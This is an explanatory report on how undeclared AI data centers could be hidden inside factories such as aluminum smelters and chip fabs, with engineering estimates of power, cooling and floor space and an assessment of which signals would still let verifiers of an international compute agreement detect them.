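# Hiding AI Data Centers Inside Industrial Sites, and How They Could Be Detected

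## What a hidden AI data center is and who would look for one

A hidden AI data center is a facility full of AI chips that its owner has not reported to those entitled to know about it. The idea comes from research on international agreements. If two states agreed to limit the training of AI systems, one concern is that either could keep a cluster the other did not know about. If both believe this is possible, neither has much reason to sign, because a state that complied would fall behind one that cheated. A factory or an electronics campus is an obvious place to worry about, since heavy power lines and cooling plant are already expected there. But a large cluster draws megawatts of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat, and both are hard to hide.

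### The terms

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. An AI cluster is a set of these chips networked closely enough to work on one job, such as training a single model. The data center is the facility around the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because one facility can host several clusters, including an unreported one. The paper also uses "cluster" more broadly, for any large stock of chips under one owner's control, even if it is spread over many places. The narrower sense suits industrial sites better, because the concern there is many chips in one place.

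People compare clusters in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip that works twice as fast counts as two. The unit is rough because a chip can be twice as fast as an H100 at arithmetic without having twice the memory. The total for a site with mixed hardware therefore depends somewhat on how the analyst converts the chips.

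A megawatt is a million watts, about the average draw of 800 American homes. It measures the rate of energy use, so a site that draws ten megawatts for an hour uses ten megawatt-hours of energy.

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement would require monitoring or impose a ban. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe two things that it could restrict. A rule might cap the capacity of a data center, or it might cap the operations that go into one training run, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). Time links the two quantities:

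operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of rated speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it reaches 40 percent of that in practice, about 3,200 H100s need ninety days to perform 10²⁵ operations, which Wasil and colleagues give as the approximate size of the largest training runs as of 2024. Half as many chips would need half a year. An owner can therefore make up for a cap on a data center's size by training for longer.

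Baker and colleagues set their threshold at "thousands" of high-end chips running for several months. They deliberately leave the number vague because one year's industrial hardware may be consumer hardware a few years later. They add that a practical agreement might set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips.

A declared facility is one that its owner has reported as required, and an undeclared data center is one that its owner was required to report but did not. An unmarked data center does not count as undeclared if its owner had no duty to report it.

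National technical means are a state's own ways of checking on another state without its consent. Arms control specialists use the phrase chiefly for satellites and signals intelligence, and this report does the same. Wasil and colleagues use it more broadly to include whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, because none of these needs the suspected state's approval. All of these methods are used to look for a signature, meaning a measurable trace, such as heat, power draw or cooling equipment, that can distinguish one kind of facility from another. A cover facility is a factory or campus whose ordinary activity would provide an innocent explanation for the signature.

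### Checking known data centers and searching for unknown ones

Baker and colleagues call the party that has to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. They divide the Verifier's work into four subgoals. Three of these are to check, at data centers whose location the Verifier already knows, that the Prover trained and ran the models it reported, that those models satisfy the rules, and that the reported jobs account for all the work the chips could have done. The remaining subgoal is to establish that no large cluster exists outside the declarations, either as an unreported part of a known AI data center or as a separate site. This report covers the search for such clusters, mainly at separate sites, because a factory is not on anyone's list of AI data centers.

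Finding a hidden data center and checking what a known one is doing call for different tools. To check a known one, a Verifier could attach devices to the network cables, meter the chips' power, or rely on security features inside the chips, all of which require the owner's cooperation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that one state cannot reliably learn from outside what another state computes, but they think satellites and intelligence work can reveal the broad shape of its investments in computing and power. Finding a data center is a more modest aim than determining what it computes, and a state can at least attempt it alone.

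Baker and colleagues reason that the chance of catching a violation is about equal to the chance at the weakest subgoal, because a violator needs only one way through and will presumably choose the safest. If inspectors would notice misuse of a known data center 95 times in 100, but intelligence services would find a hidden one 30 times in 100, the agreement would catch about 30 violations in 100. Better meters in the known data centers would not raise that figure. This reasoning assumes that the violator knows the odds and does not mind the extra cost of building in secret. It also leaves out mixed strategies, in which a state runs half of a forbidden project in a hidden site and secretly runs the other half in declared ones. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each subgoal, for example half the amount that matters for the agreement.

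A state can't directly prove that it has no hidden data center, though it can show that one exists by letting the Verifier inspect it. The Verifier can only search and become more confident that there is none, and Baker and colleagues allow that it may have to settle for about 90 percent confidence.

They recommend counting AI chips rather than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space, whereas AI chips are used for little except AI. This matters for factories because power lines and waste heat, which are among the easiest things to observe from outside a fence, would also be present at a smelter or a chip plant.

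The two papers disagree about how much overhead imaging can help. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" because the heat of the chips is hard to mask, though they concede that a state might disguise a data center as another energy-hungry facility, such as a power plant. Baker and colleagues put satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to their main methods, which include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. Neither position rests on trials at real sites, so the disagreement is a matter of judgment that only measurements can settle. Wasil and colleagues drew on informal interviews and a literature review that they say was not systematic. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts for a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review.

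### Who keeps a data center quiet, and from whom

Much of the secrecy around data centers is ordinary business discretion. A company may not want competitors to know how many chips it has, or a landowner to know which rich firm is behind an offer. This breaks no rules as long as the company gives the authorities the information it owes them. Competitors, investors, journalists and independent researchers look for these sites using building permits and commercial satellite pictures. Baker and colleagues do not think commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to declaring sites. Companies guard their model weights and algorithms most closely, and an address reveals neither. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Commercial secrecy still makes a Verifier's work harder, because a building kept quiet for business reasons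 may look the same from orbit as one kept quiet for worse reasons. This can easily lead to false positives, ordinary sites wrongly flagged as hidden data centers.

Evading export controls is different because it breaks a law, though the law is the exporting country's. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and a number of other states. The evader usually has to hide the origin of the chips or the identity of the user, and the building may stand in full view. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its controls in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the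 United States are exempt. The Commerce Department, customs services and the chip makers look for evasion, and they start from invoices and shipping records more than from photographs. The two problems overlap when smuggled chips could fill a cluster that would not appear in any buyer's records.

Most of the research concerns data centers hidden in violation of an agreement. The violator could be a government, or a company acting with its government's help or without its knowledge. Baker and colleagues expect a host government to notice a large violation on its own territory sooner than foreigners would, so its silence would be a sign of complicity. The other parties to the agreement would search using national technical means, and an international body might search on behalf of all parties. Both arrangements have precedents in nuclear arms control. The Americans and Soviets checked each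 other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks its member states. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency routinely uses satellite images to test what states report and to plan its inspections.

An agreement could add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspect site. The observing state would then need only enough suspicion from satellite images to justify a visit, instead of having to prove its case from a distance. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal as a violation in its own right. However, each false positive would send foreign inspectors into a working factory.

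### Why the question is live in 2026

No binding international limit on AI computing is in force as of December 2026, so there is no treaty for a hidden data center to violate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but exceeding it only gives a model's developer extra duties and does not prohibit the model. In autumn 2026, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* said the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Research on finding hidden data centers is therefore preparation for an agreement that may never be reached.

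In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies added their support for this preparation in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on the prospect that AI systems will soon automate AI research. One copy carries 1,171 names. The signatories want the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing development across the whole industry, and they write that the world lacks such tools today. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, among them. They are asking for the means to slow down and not yet for a slowdown, which is probably why so many people with a stake in the AI race could sign.

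In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a forum on AI that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the official statements from both governments. Each provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a cap on computing or inspection rights.

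The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not go much further. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At home, his administration has a voluntary accord with the big AI companies. The milestones in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*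 cover an external auditor and a process for internal controls, due by 31 December 2026, and a board committee's review and minimum control standards, due by 31 January 2027.

Researchers have meanwhile continued to design limits that governments have not asked for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want Washington and Beijing to head a group of states that would cap the size of training runs. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust each other. Another group proposed in October to stop producing chips that can train new models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of that group, argues that an evader could perhaps train a small model undetected, but would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's best systems. This estimate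 comes from advocates of the proposal and applies only to an evader trying to pass the frontier. Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which a search would have to find much smaller sites because developers can split training among many small data centers and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

Methods for monitoring known data centers have also advanced. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how companies could log every job on their chips and let auditors check the log. They believe that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. But such methods are not in place, and Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily,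 concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review from 1 December, that a pause agreed now would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. If he is right, an early agreement would depend more on the search for hidden sites than a later one would, because with the known data centers off, an undeclared cluster would be the main way left to cheat.

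## Engineering estimates: the power, cooling and space an AI cluster needs

### From the grid connection to the outside air

A large cluster usually takes its electricity from the grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Equipment inside the building lowers the voltage again and supplies power during short interruptions, and power supplies in the servers convert the electricity to direct current at the low voltages that chips use. Diesel generators cover longer outages, and some sites also run their own gas turbines. Each conversion loses a little energy as heat.

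The chips turn the rest into heat too. They calculate by switching transistors on and off, and resistance in the circuits converts the energy of each switch into heat. Almost none of the energy stays in the stored model, and the light that carries data out through fibre connections removes a negligible amount. A cluster that draws 10 MW therefore has to shed about 10 MW of heat for as long as it runs, or the chips overheat and shut down.

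Less than half of an AI data center's electricity reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that when recent Nvidia systems run at their peak, about 41 of every 100 watts the data center uses go to the GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells). Another 22 go to ordinary processors, storage and links in the same servers, and 9 to network switches and other computing equipment. The remaining 28 or so run the cooling and lighting or are lost in the power equipment.

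Engineers call the power that all the computing equipment needs "IT power". The whole facility needs more, and the ratio of its total power to its IT power is called power usage effectiveness. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so a site with 10 MW of IT power needs 12 to 14 MW in all. The cooling plant has to remove the heat from the computing equipment, power supplies and lights, so its capacity falls between the IT power and the total. Cooling capacity tracks power closely enough that Epoch estimates a site's power by counting the fans on its cooling equipment. The estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of other available values. This test favors the model because Epoch had tuned it on some of the same data, and errors of up to a factor of two would be consistent with manufacturers' specifications.

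All of these numbers are for capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because chips sometimes sit idle and equipment needs maintenance.

### How the needs grow with the number of chips

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, worked out what a cluster would look like at three sizes. The first three rows of the table follow their work, except for the middle column and the floor areas of the two smallest clusters. The last row extends their scale tenfold.

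| H100-equivalents | Power and heat, rounded | Peak total power if the chips are H100s | Floor area | Usual cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.17–0.19 MW | about 30 m² (one 12-meter container) | two to six air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.7–1.9 MW | 200–300 m² (scaled) | air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17–19 MW | about 2,000 m² | cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant |
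| 100,000 | 100 MW | 170–190 MW | 20,000–26,000 m² (scaled) | cooling towers or dozens of air-cooled chillers |

A chiller is a large refrigerator that takes heat out of the building's water. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its hot coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower outdoors, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. If evaporation removed all the heat, a 10 MW cluster would lose about 360 cubic meters of water a day.

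Koopmanschap and Barten's rounded figure of one kilowatt per chip is too low for a cluster of actual H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, giving 1.27 kW before cooling. Existing sites use a little more. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the first 100,000 H100s at this data center in Memphis needed 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kW each. The middle column of the table adds cooling and losses to that. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* puts a much smaller cluster, with 11,000 H100s and some 1,400 older chips, at 17 MW of IT power, in part of a building shared with other tenants. The rounded figure suits newer chips better, because they do more work per watt.

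Colossus 1 also provides a check on the floor-area estimate. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built it openly in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. When it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, it was the largest site on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI, citing the building's architects, gives the main building's area as 785,000 square feet (about 73,000 m²). It now holds 276,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,600 m² per 10,000. This is reasonably close to Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 2,000 m², which they based on a single set of satellite images. The land around the building can matter more than the floor area. Including substations and other outdoor equipment, the Memphis site covers more than five times the area of its main building, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about ten times the area of its main buildings.

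The change in cooling equipment between 1 and 10 MW is the most important step in the table for anyone searching from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten write that cooling towers and large water-cooled plants become economical at 5 to 10 MW. A small building with a large array of towers would look odd. They cite a 2018 US Energy Information Administration survey that found cooling towers at 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² but at only 3 percent of the rest. Smaller clusters would use more common cooling equipment. Air-cooled chillers also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and 43 percent of commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units like those that would cool 100 chips.

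Three percent still amounts to well over a hundred thousand smaller buildings with a cooling tower, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings. Many of these towers will be small rooftop models instead of the tall arrays that Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. The survey leaves out factories, many of which need cooling towers for their own processes, so its percentages apply to a cluster in an office park but not to one on an industrial site.

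### What 10,000 chips can train

Suppose that 10,000 H100s train a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If they reach 40 percent of their rated speed, which is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, they perform

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

At 17 to 19 MW, the run would use some 40 to 45 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

This is about as much computation as it took to train the best models of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Together, those A100s had about three quarters of the rated speed of 10,000 H100s.

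Training runs have since grown much larger. According to Epoch AI, the largest with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The example cluster would need four years to do the same. Developers publish little about their newer runs, but Epoch finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a leading run in mid-2026 used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s twenty years. A hidden cluster of this size could reproduce a model like GPT-4 but could not keep up with leading developers through computing power alone.

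Whether that matters depends on what an agreement forbids, and the proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the strictest proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive would ban runs above 10²⁷. The example cluster would exceed the lower limit in three days and the higher one in eight years. Even 1,000 H100s, which would fit in a few hundred square meters, would exceed the lower limit within a month.

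The calculation is conservative in assuming 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's rated speed is twice as high. If the chips still achieved 40 percent of their rated speed, the total would be 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Today's better algorithms could also allow the cluster to train a model that surpasses GPT-4 with the same number of operations.

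### Power per H100-equivalent

A cluster's heat comes from the power it uses, so more efficient chips produce less heat to detect for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei's Ascend chips has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that a Microsoft site in Georgia with Nvidia's B200s has 769,000 on 636 MW. Huawei's site therefore needs two and a half times as much power for the same computing. The table makes the same comparison for these sites and two others in Epoch's database, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

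| Site | Chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2.1 kW | 4,800 |
| Colossus 1 in September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 1.39 kW | 7,200 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1.27 kW | 7,900 |
| Google Omaha | several generations of Google's TPU chips | 1.19 kW | 8,400 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 0.85 kW | 11,800 |
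| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia B200 | 0.83 kW | 12,100 |
| Google Omaha as projected for 2028 | Google TPUs | 0.44 kW | 22,900 |

Some of these ratios are inferred rather than measured. When Epoch doesn't know how many chips a site has, it estimates the number from the site's power and the chips' data sheets, so dividing power by the number of chips mostly reproduces the data-sheet figure. The ratios for the two Colossus sites are firmer because the owner disclosed chip numbers for both. For the first phase of Colossus 2, the owner also disclosed the power, 210 MW for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers. It counts the processors as 278,000 H100-equivalents and, after adding power for the other computing equipment, gets 0.86 kW per H100-equivalent.

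The research firm SemiAnalysis separately calculated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, needs 2.5 times as much power per operation as the equivalent Nvidia system. SemiAnalysis compared the systems on 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch uses 8-bit, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of precision. Epoch's estimate for Horinger is less settled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November it cut the computing from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and the power from 184 to 170 MW, though the ratio of power to computing hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that one in five of its power estimates may be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

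A state that had to rely on Huawei's Ascend chips would need 21 MW of IT power for 10,000 H100-equivalents, compared with a little over 8 MW with Nvidia's B200s. Export controls on Nvidia's chips may therefore have the side effect of making a hidden cluster easier to find, because less efficient chips produce more heat that has to be hidden. A state that smuggled in B200s would have less heat to hide, which would make its cluster harder to find.

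An owner can also add computing faster than power at an existing site. In July 2025, SpaceXAI added 30,000 B200s to Colossus 1, equivalent to 76,000 H100s, for 62 MW. The same computing on H100s would have taken about 106 MW. Epoch expects Google to increase the power at Omaha by two thirds by 2028 and the computing four and a half times. With each new generation of chips, an agreement that set a limit in megawatts would allow more computing, and a search that ignored every site below a fixed power draw could miss more of it.

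### What liquid cooling changes outdoors

The newer chips sit much closer together. Epoch AI describes a standard Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs that draws over 100 kW on about half a square meter of floor. That is ten times the power of a common rack in a data center without AI chips. Air can't carry heat away fast enough at this density, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water that leaves the room.

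The floor area can therefore be much smaller. Epoch's figures for Colossus 1 imply that a B200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so 55 such racks would hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. The racks would occupy less than 30 m². Aisles, pumps and electrical equipment need far more room than that, but the whole cluster could still fit in less than 2,000 m². A search based on building size could easily miss a modern cluster.

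Liquid cooling doesn't change the amount of heat a cluster produces, but it makes the heat harder to release inconspicuously. A building with a low power density can blow warm air out through its walls. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely, because the hot water from liquid cooling has to pass through outdoor equipment. For now, a very large cluster can still lack the outdoor fans that observers look for first.

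Liquid cooling also widens the choice of outdoor equipment. Liquid removes heat from chips so well that the water can stay fairly warm, and outside air can then cool it for much of the year with little or no refrigeration. Dry coolers, which use large fans to move air over coils, can do this without evaporating water. A site's size alone does not determine which equipment it uses. Colossus 2 combines dry coolers with air-cooled chillers, although at 946 MW it is far above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten would expect cooling towers. Its neighbor Colossus 1 had replaced all of its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers by February 2026.

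Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers look quite different from above. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW by Epoch AI's estimate. A Google building in Omaha gets rid of roughly the same amount of heat with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A 10 MW cluster would need about six of the chillers or a third of one such tower. Towers can also give off visible vapor, which Epoch took as a sign that the Huawei site was running. Dry coolers give off none, and analysts can mistake them for towers. When Epoch did so at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model returned 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was clearly unrealistic for the building's size. The same mistake would be harder to notice on a small site, where the wrong estimate would still be plausible.

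## Engineering arguments: what a factory site can and cannot mask

A large factory may provide an innocent explanation for the power lines feeding an AI cluster inside it, which a cluster on open land would lack. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, made a strong version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. Asked what Xi Jinping should do if he came to believe that more computing power makes better AI, Patel said China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months. He doubted that outsiders would notice, because a gigawatt is little compared with the power used by all the factories being built there. He then suggested that the state could shut an aluminum smelter and run AI chips on its electricity. He thought the world's largest smelter was in China and used "north of 5 gigawatts". He did not know whether anyone could tell the difference, since China could easily build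 ten more smelters to replace the lost metal.

Some versions of the argument use a steel plant instead of a smelter, but they are weaker because an arc-furnace steel mill has far less electricity that could be diverted to a data center. Patel was thinking aloud, and he did not discuss what a satellite or an informant might detect at the smelter. His fellow guest Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, had just suggested that a huge centralized project would attract attention and perhaps sabotage.

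In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take nearly the opposite view and call secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required". They are writing about an American project to build superintelligence and keep it from China. They argue that a rival could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Their larger argument is that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack. Secrecy would be one way to avoid that danger, but they rule it out by reasoning and do not test whether it is possible.

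Both claims could be true. A government might learn from its rival's chip orders and the disappearance of its rival's researchers that a large project exists, without learning which factory houses it. Katzke and Futerman's argument only requires the rival to know that it is falling behind, whereas a challenge inspection requires a specific location. The two claims also concern different countries, and an American project would leave permits and press reports that a Chinese one might not.

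The argument from scale hardly applies to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which needs less than 20 MW. Patel said that China's best models at the time seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000 GPUs. The leading developers' clusters have since become far larger.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) lend Patel some support in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* They calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods. In open water at a depth of 35 meters, the heat would probably not show at the surface. But only a few shipyards could make the pods, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships could lay the power cables, so satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction. Teague and colleagues think an underground site would be easier to set up secretly, and a disguised factory easier still, because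 equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, staff attract no notice and there is little to build. They concede that sites on land may be easier to detect once they are running. Their ranking of factories is an informed opinion, since they did calculations only for underwater sites.

### How much electricity a factory could lend

Aluminum smelters are the most generous hosts. A smelter passes a current through molten material to split alumina, a white powder refined from ore, into aluminum and oxygen. SMM's *Indonesia's Aluminum Industry Expansion Hinges on Reliable Electricity Supply* (2026) gives the usual consumption as 12 to 15 MWh per tonne of metal. Tomago, Australia's largest smelter, makes up to 590,000 tonnes a year according to the trade publication AlCircle. Its average load is therefore about

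590,000 tonnes × 12 to 15 MWh per tonne ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 810 to 1,010 MW.

The same calculation gives 380 to 480 MW for Kuala Tanjung in Indonesia, which makes around 280,000 tonnes. Smelters arrange their electrolytic cells, or pots, in long rows called potlines, and ABB Review (2007) put the power rating of the largest at 600 MW. Some smelters have their own power plants. GE Vernova describes a 1,792 MW plant for Alba in Bahrain, which it calls the world's largest single-site smelter. According to GE, EGA's Dubai smelter is the second largest, has a 2,350 MW plant and uses most of the plant's output.

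An arc-furnace steel mill melts scrap with electricity. Heating a tonne of iron from room temperature until it melts takes a little under 0.4 MWh. A mill that melts a million tonnes a year therefore needs an estimated 45 MW of electricity on average, assuming that heat from gas burned in the furnace roughly offsets the heat that escapes.

There is no such shortcut for a chip fab (a factory that makes chips) or an electronics assembly campus, because they use power for air cleaning, pumps and machinery that differ from plant to plant. The table uses illustrative loads of 100 MW for a large fab and 20 MW for an assembly campus. The percentages show the cluster's load as a share of the factory's original load.

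| Site | Electrical load | 10 MW cluster | 100 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGA's Dubai smelter | 2,350 MW (capacity of its power plant) | 0.4% | 4% |
| Alba smelter, Bahrain | 1,792 MW (capacity of one power plant) | 0.6% | 6% |
| Tomago smelter, Australia | 810–1,010 MW (from output) | 1% | 10–12% |
| One very large potline | 600 MW (rating) | 2% | 17% |
| Kuala Tanjung smelter, Indonesia | 380–480 MW (from output) | 2–3% | 21–26% |
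| Large chip fab | 100 MW (assumed) | 10% | 100% |
| Arc-furnace steel mill, 1 million tonnes a year | about 45 MW (from the heat of melting) | 22% | 220% |
| Electronics assembly campus | 20 MW (assumed) | 50% | 500% |

A 10 MW cluster would be too small to notice in the electricity use of any of these smelters. In the steel mill, it would be more than a fifth of the load, and a 100 MW cluster would need more than twice the power the whole mill uses.

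Patel's 5 GW looks high for a single smelter. It is more than twice the capacity of the Dubai power plant and would be enough to produce 2.9 to 3.7 million tonnes of aluminum a year, five or six times Tomago's output. His argument doesn't depend on the figure, though, because a smelter of one or two gigawatts would also be large enough. One large potline uses enough electricity for more than 300,000 H100s, and 5 GW would power well over 2.5 million. Patel estimated that China was getting somewhat more than a million Nvidia chips a year and making fewer than a million of its own. By his numbers, China would have run short of chips long before it ran short of electricity. The host also concluded that any control would have to work through the chips.

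### Whether production has to fall

If the grid connection has spare capacity, the factory can maintain its output and the site draws more power. If the connection is full, the factory has to give up a megawatt for every megawatt the cluster uses. At Tomago, a 100 MW cluster would then reduce aluminum production by 58,000 to 73,000 tonnes a year, or about a tenth. A 10 MW cluster would reduce it by about 1 percent, which is less than four days' production and could be explained by an ordinary breakdown.

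A smelter and a cluster can't take turns using the same power. According to the Australian Aluminium Council's fact sheet *Decarbonisation of the Australian Electricity Supply* (2026), a smelter's pots run at about 950°C, and the metal starts to solidify after around 75 minutes without electricity. The smelter can then lose the potline, which takes months to rebuild and restart. Smelters can cut their load sharply in less than a minute to help the grid in an emergency, but they cope badly with several interruptions in quick succession. A training run lasts for months, so to power one, the smelter would have to accept a small permanent reduction in its load or close a potline for good. An arc furnace pauses between batches, but the cluster would still be running when the next batch started, so the site's grid connection would have to carry both loads.

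An analyst who knew a smelter's electricity use and output could look for a mismatch. If production stayed the same, a 100 MW cluster at Tomago would add about 1.5 MWh to the apparent consumption per tonne. That is half the gap between the most and least efficient smelters in SMM's range, so Tomago would not look unusual compared with other smelters, though the increase would stand out more against its own past figures. A 10 MW cluster would add only 0.15 MWh per tonne, which is probably too little to notice in either comparison. The check works for metals because a tonne of aluminum always takes roughly the same energy. It would work much less well for a chip fab, whose product mix changes and whose output is harder to count from outside.

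### What stays visible

| Option | Signal it weakens | Signal it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a working factory's load | The cluster's power draw, which becomes a small part of the total | A rise in total draw, or too little output for the electricity used; additional cooling plant |
| Replacing a closed production line | The change in power draw, and the need for a new grid connection | Missing output; fewer deliveries of raw material; changes in the workforce; new cooling plant |
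| Using an existing shell | Building work and the look of the building | New cooling plant, transformers or generators outdoors; deliveries of servers |
| Building underground | The building itself | Excavation; outlets for the heat; a power supply; vibration |

All four options leave the purchase of the chips untouched, and none of them removes the heat.

A smelter would hide a data center's electricity use better than a chip fab would, but it would hide the cooling equipment less well. Smelting pots have to stay hot, so a closed potline frees hundreds of megawatts but leaves little cooling equipment to reuse. The data center would need rows of chillers or cooling towers where the smelter had none. A chip fab already has chillers for its cleanrooms, so a few more would attract less notice. But a fab has less power to spare, and a 100 MW cluster could double both its electricity use and its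 cooling needs.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a steady 10 MW load to blend in with smelters, fabs, paper mills and chemical plants, so the size of the load would not identify an AI cluster. But checking both a site's power use and its appearance from above narrows the list of suspects more than either check alone, because a site that looks normal on one may look unusual on the other.

Deliveries would change as well. Chemically, each tonne of aluminum requires at least 1.9 tonnes of alumina, so Tomago at full output needs more than 1.1 million tonnes a year. If a smelter of that size secretly stopped making metal, the ships or trains that supply it would have to stop or keep delivering alumina it no longer used. Patel's ten replacement smelters would keep national production figures up, but they would not restore traffic at the converted site, and they would also be large building projects.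 Teague and colleagues assume that crates of electronics are routine at industrial sites in general, which is true of an electronics campus but not of a smelter. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments use customs data to track the key components of large computing facilities, which could help if the equipment crossed a border.

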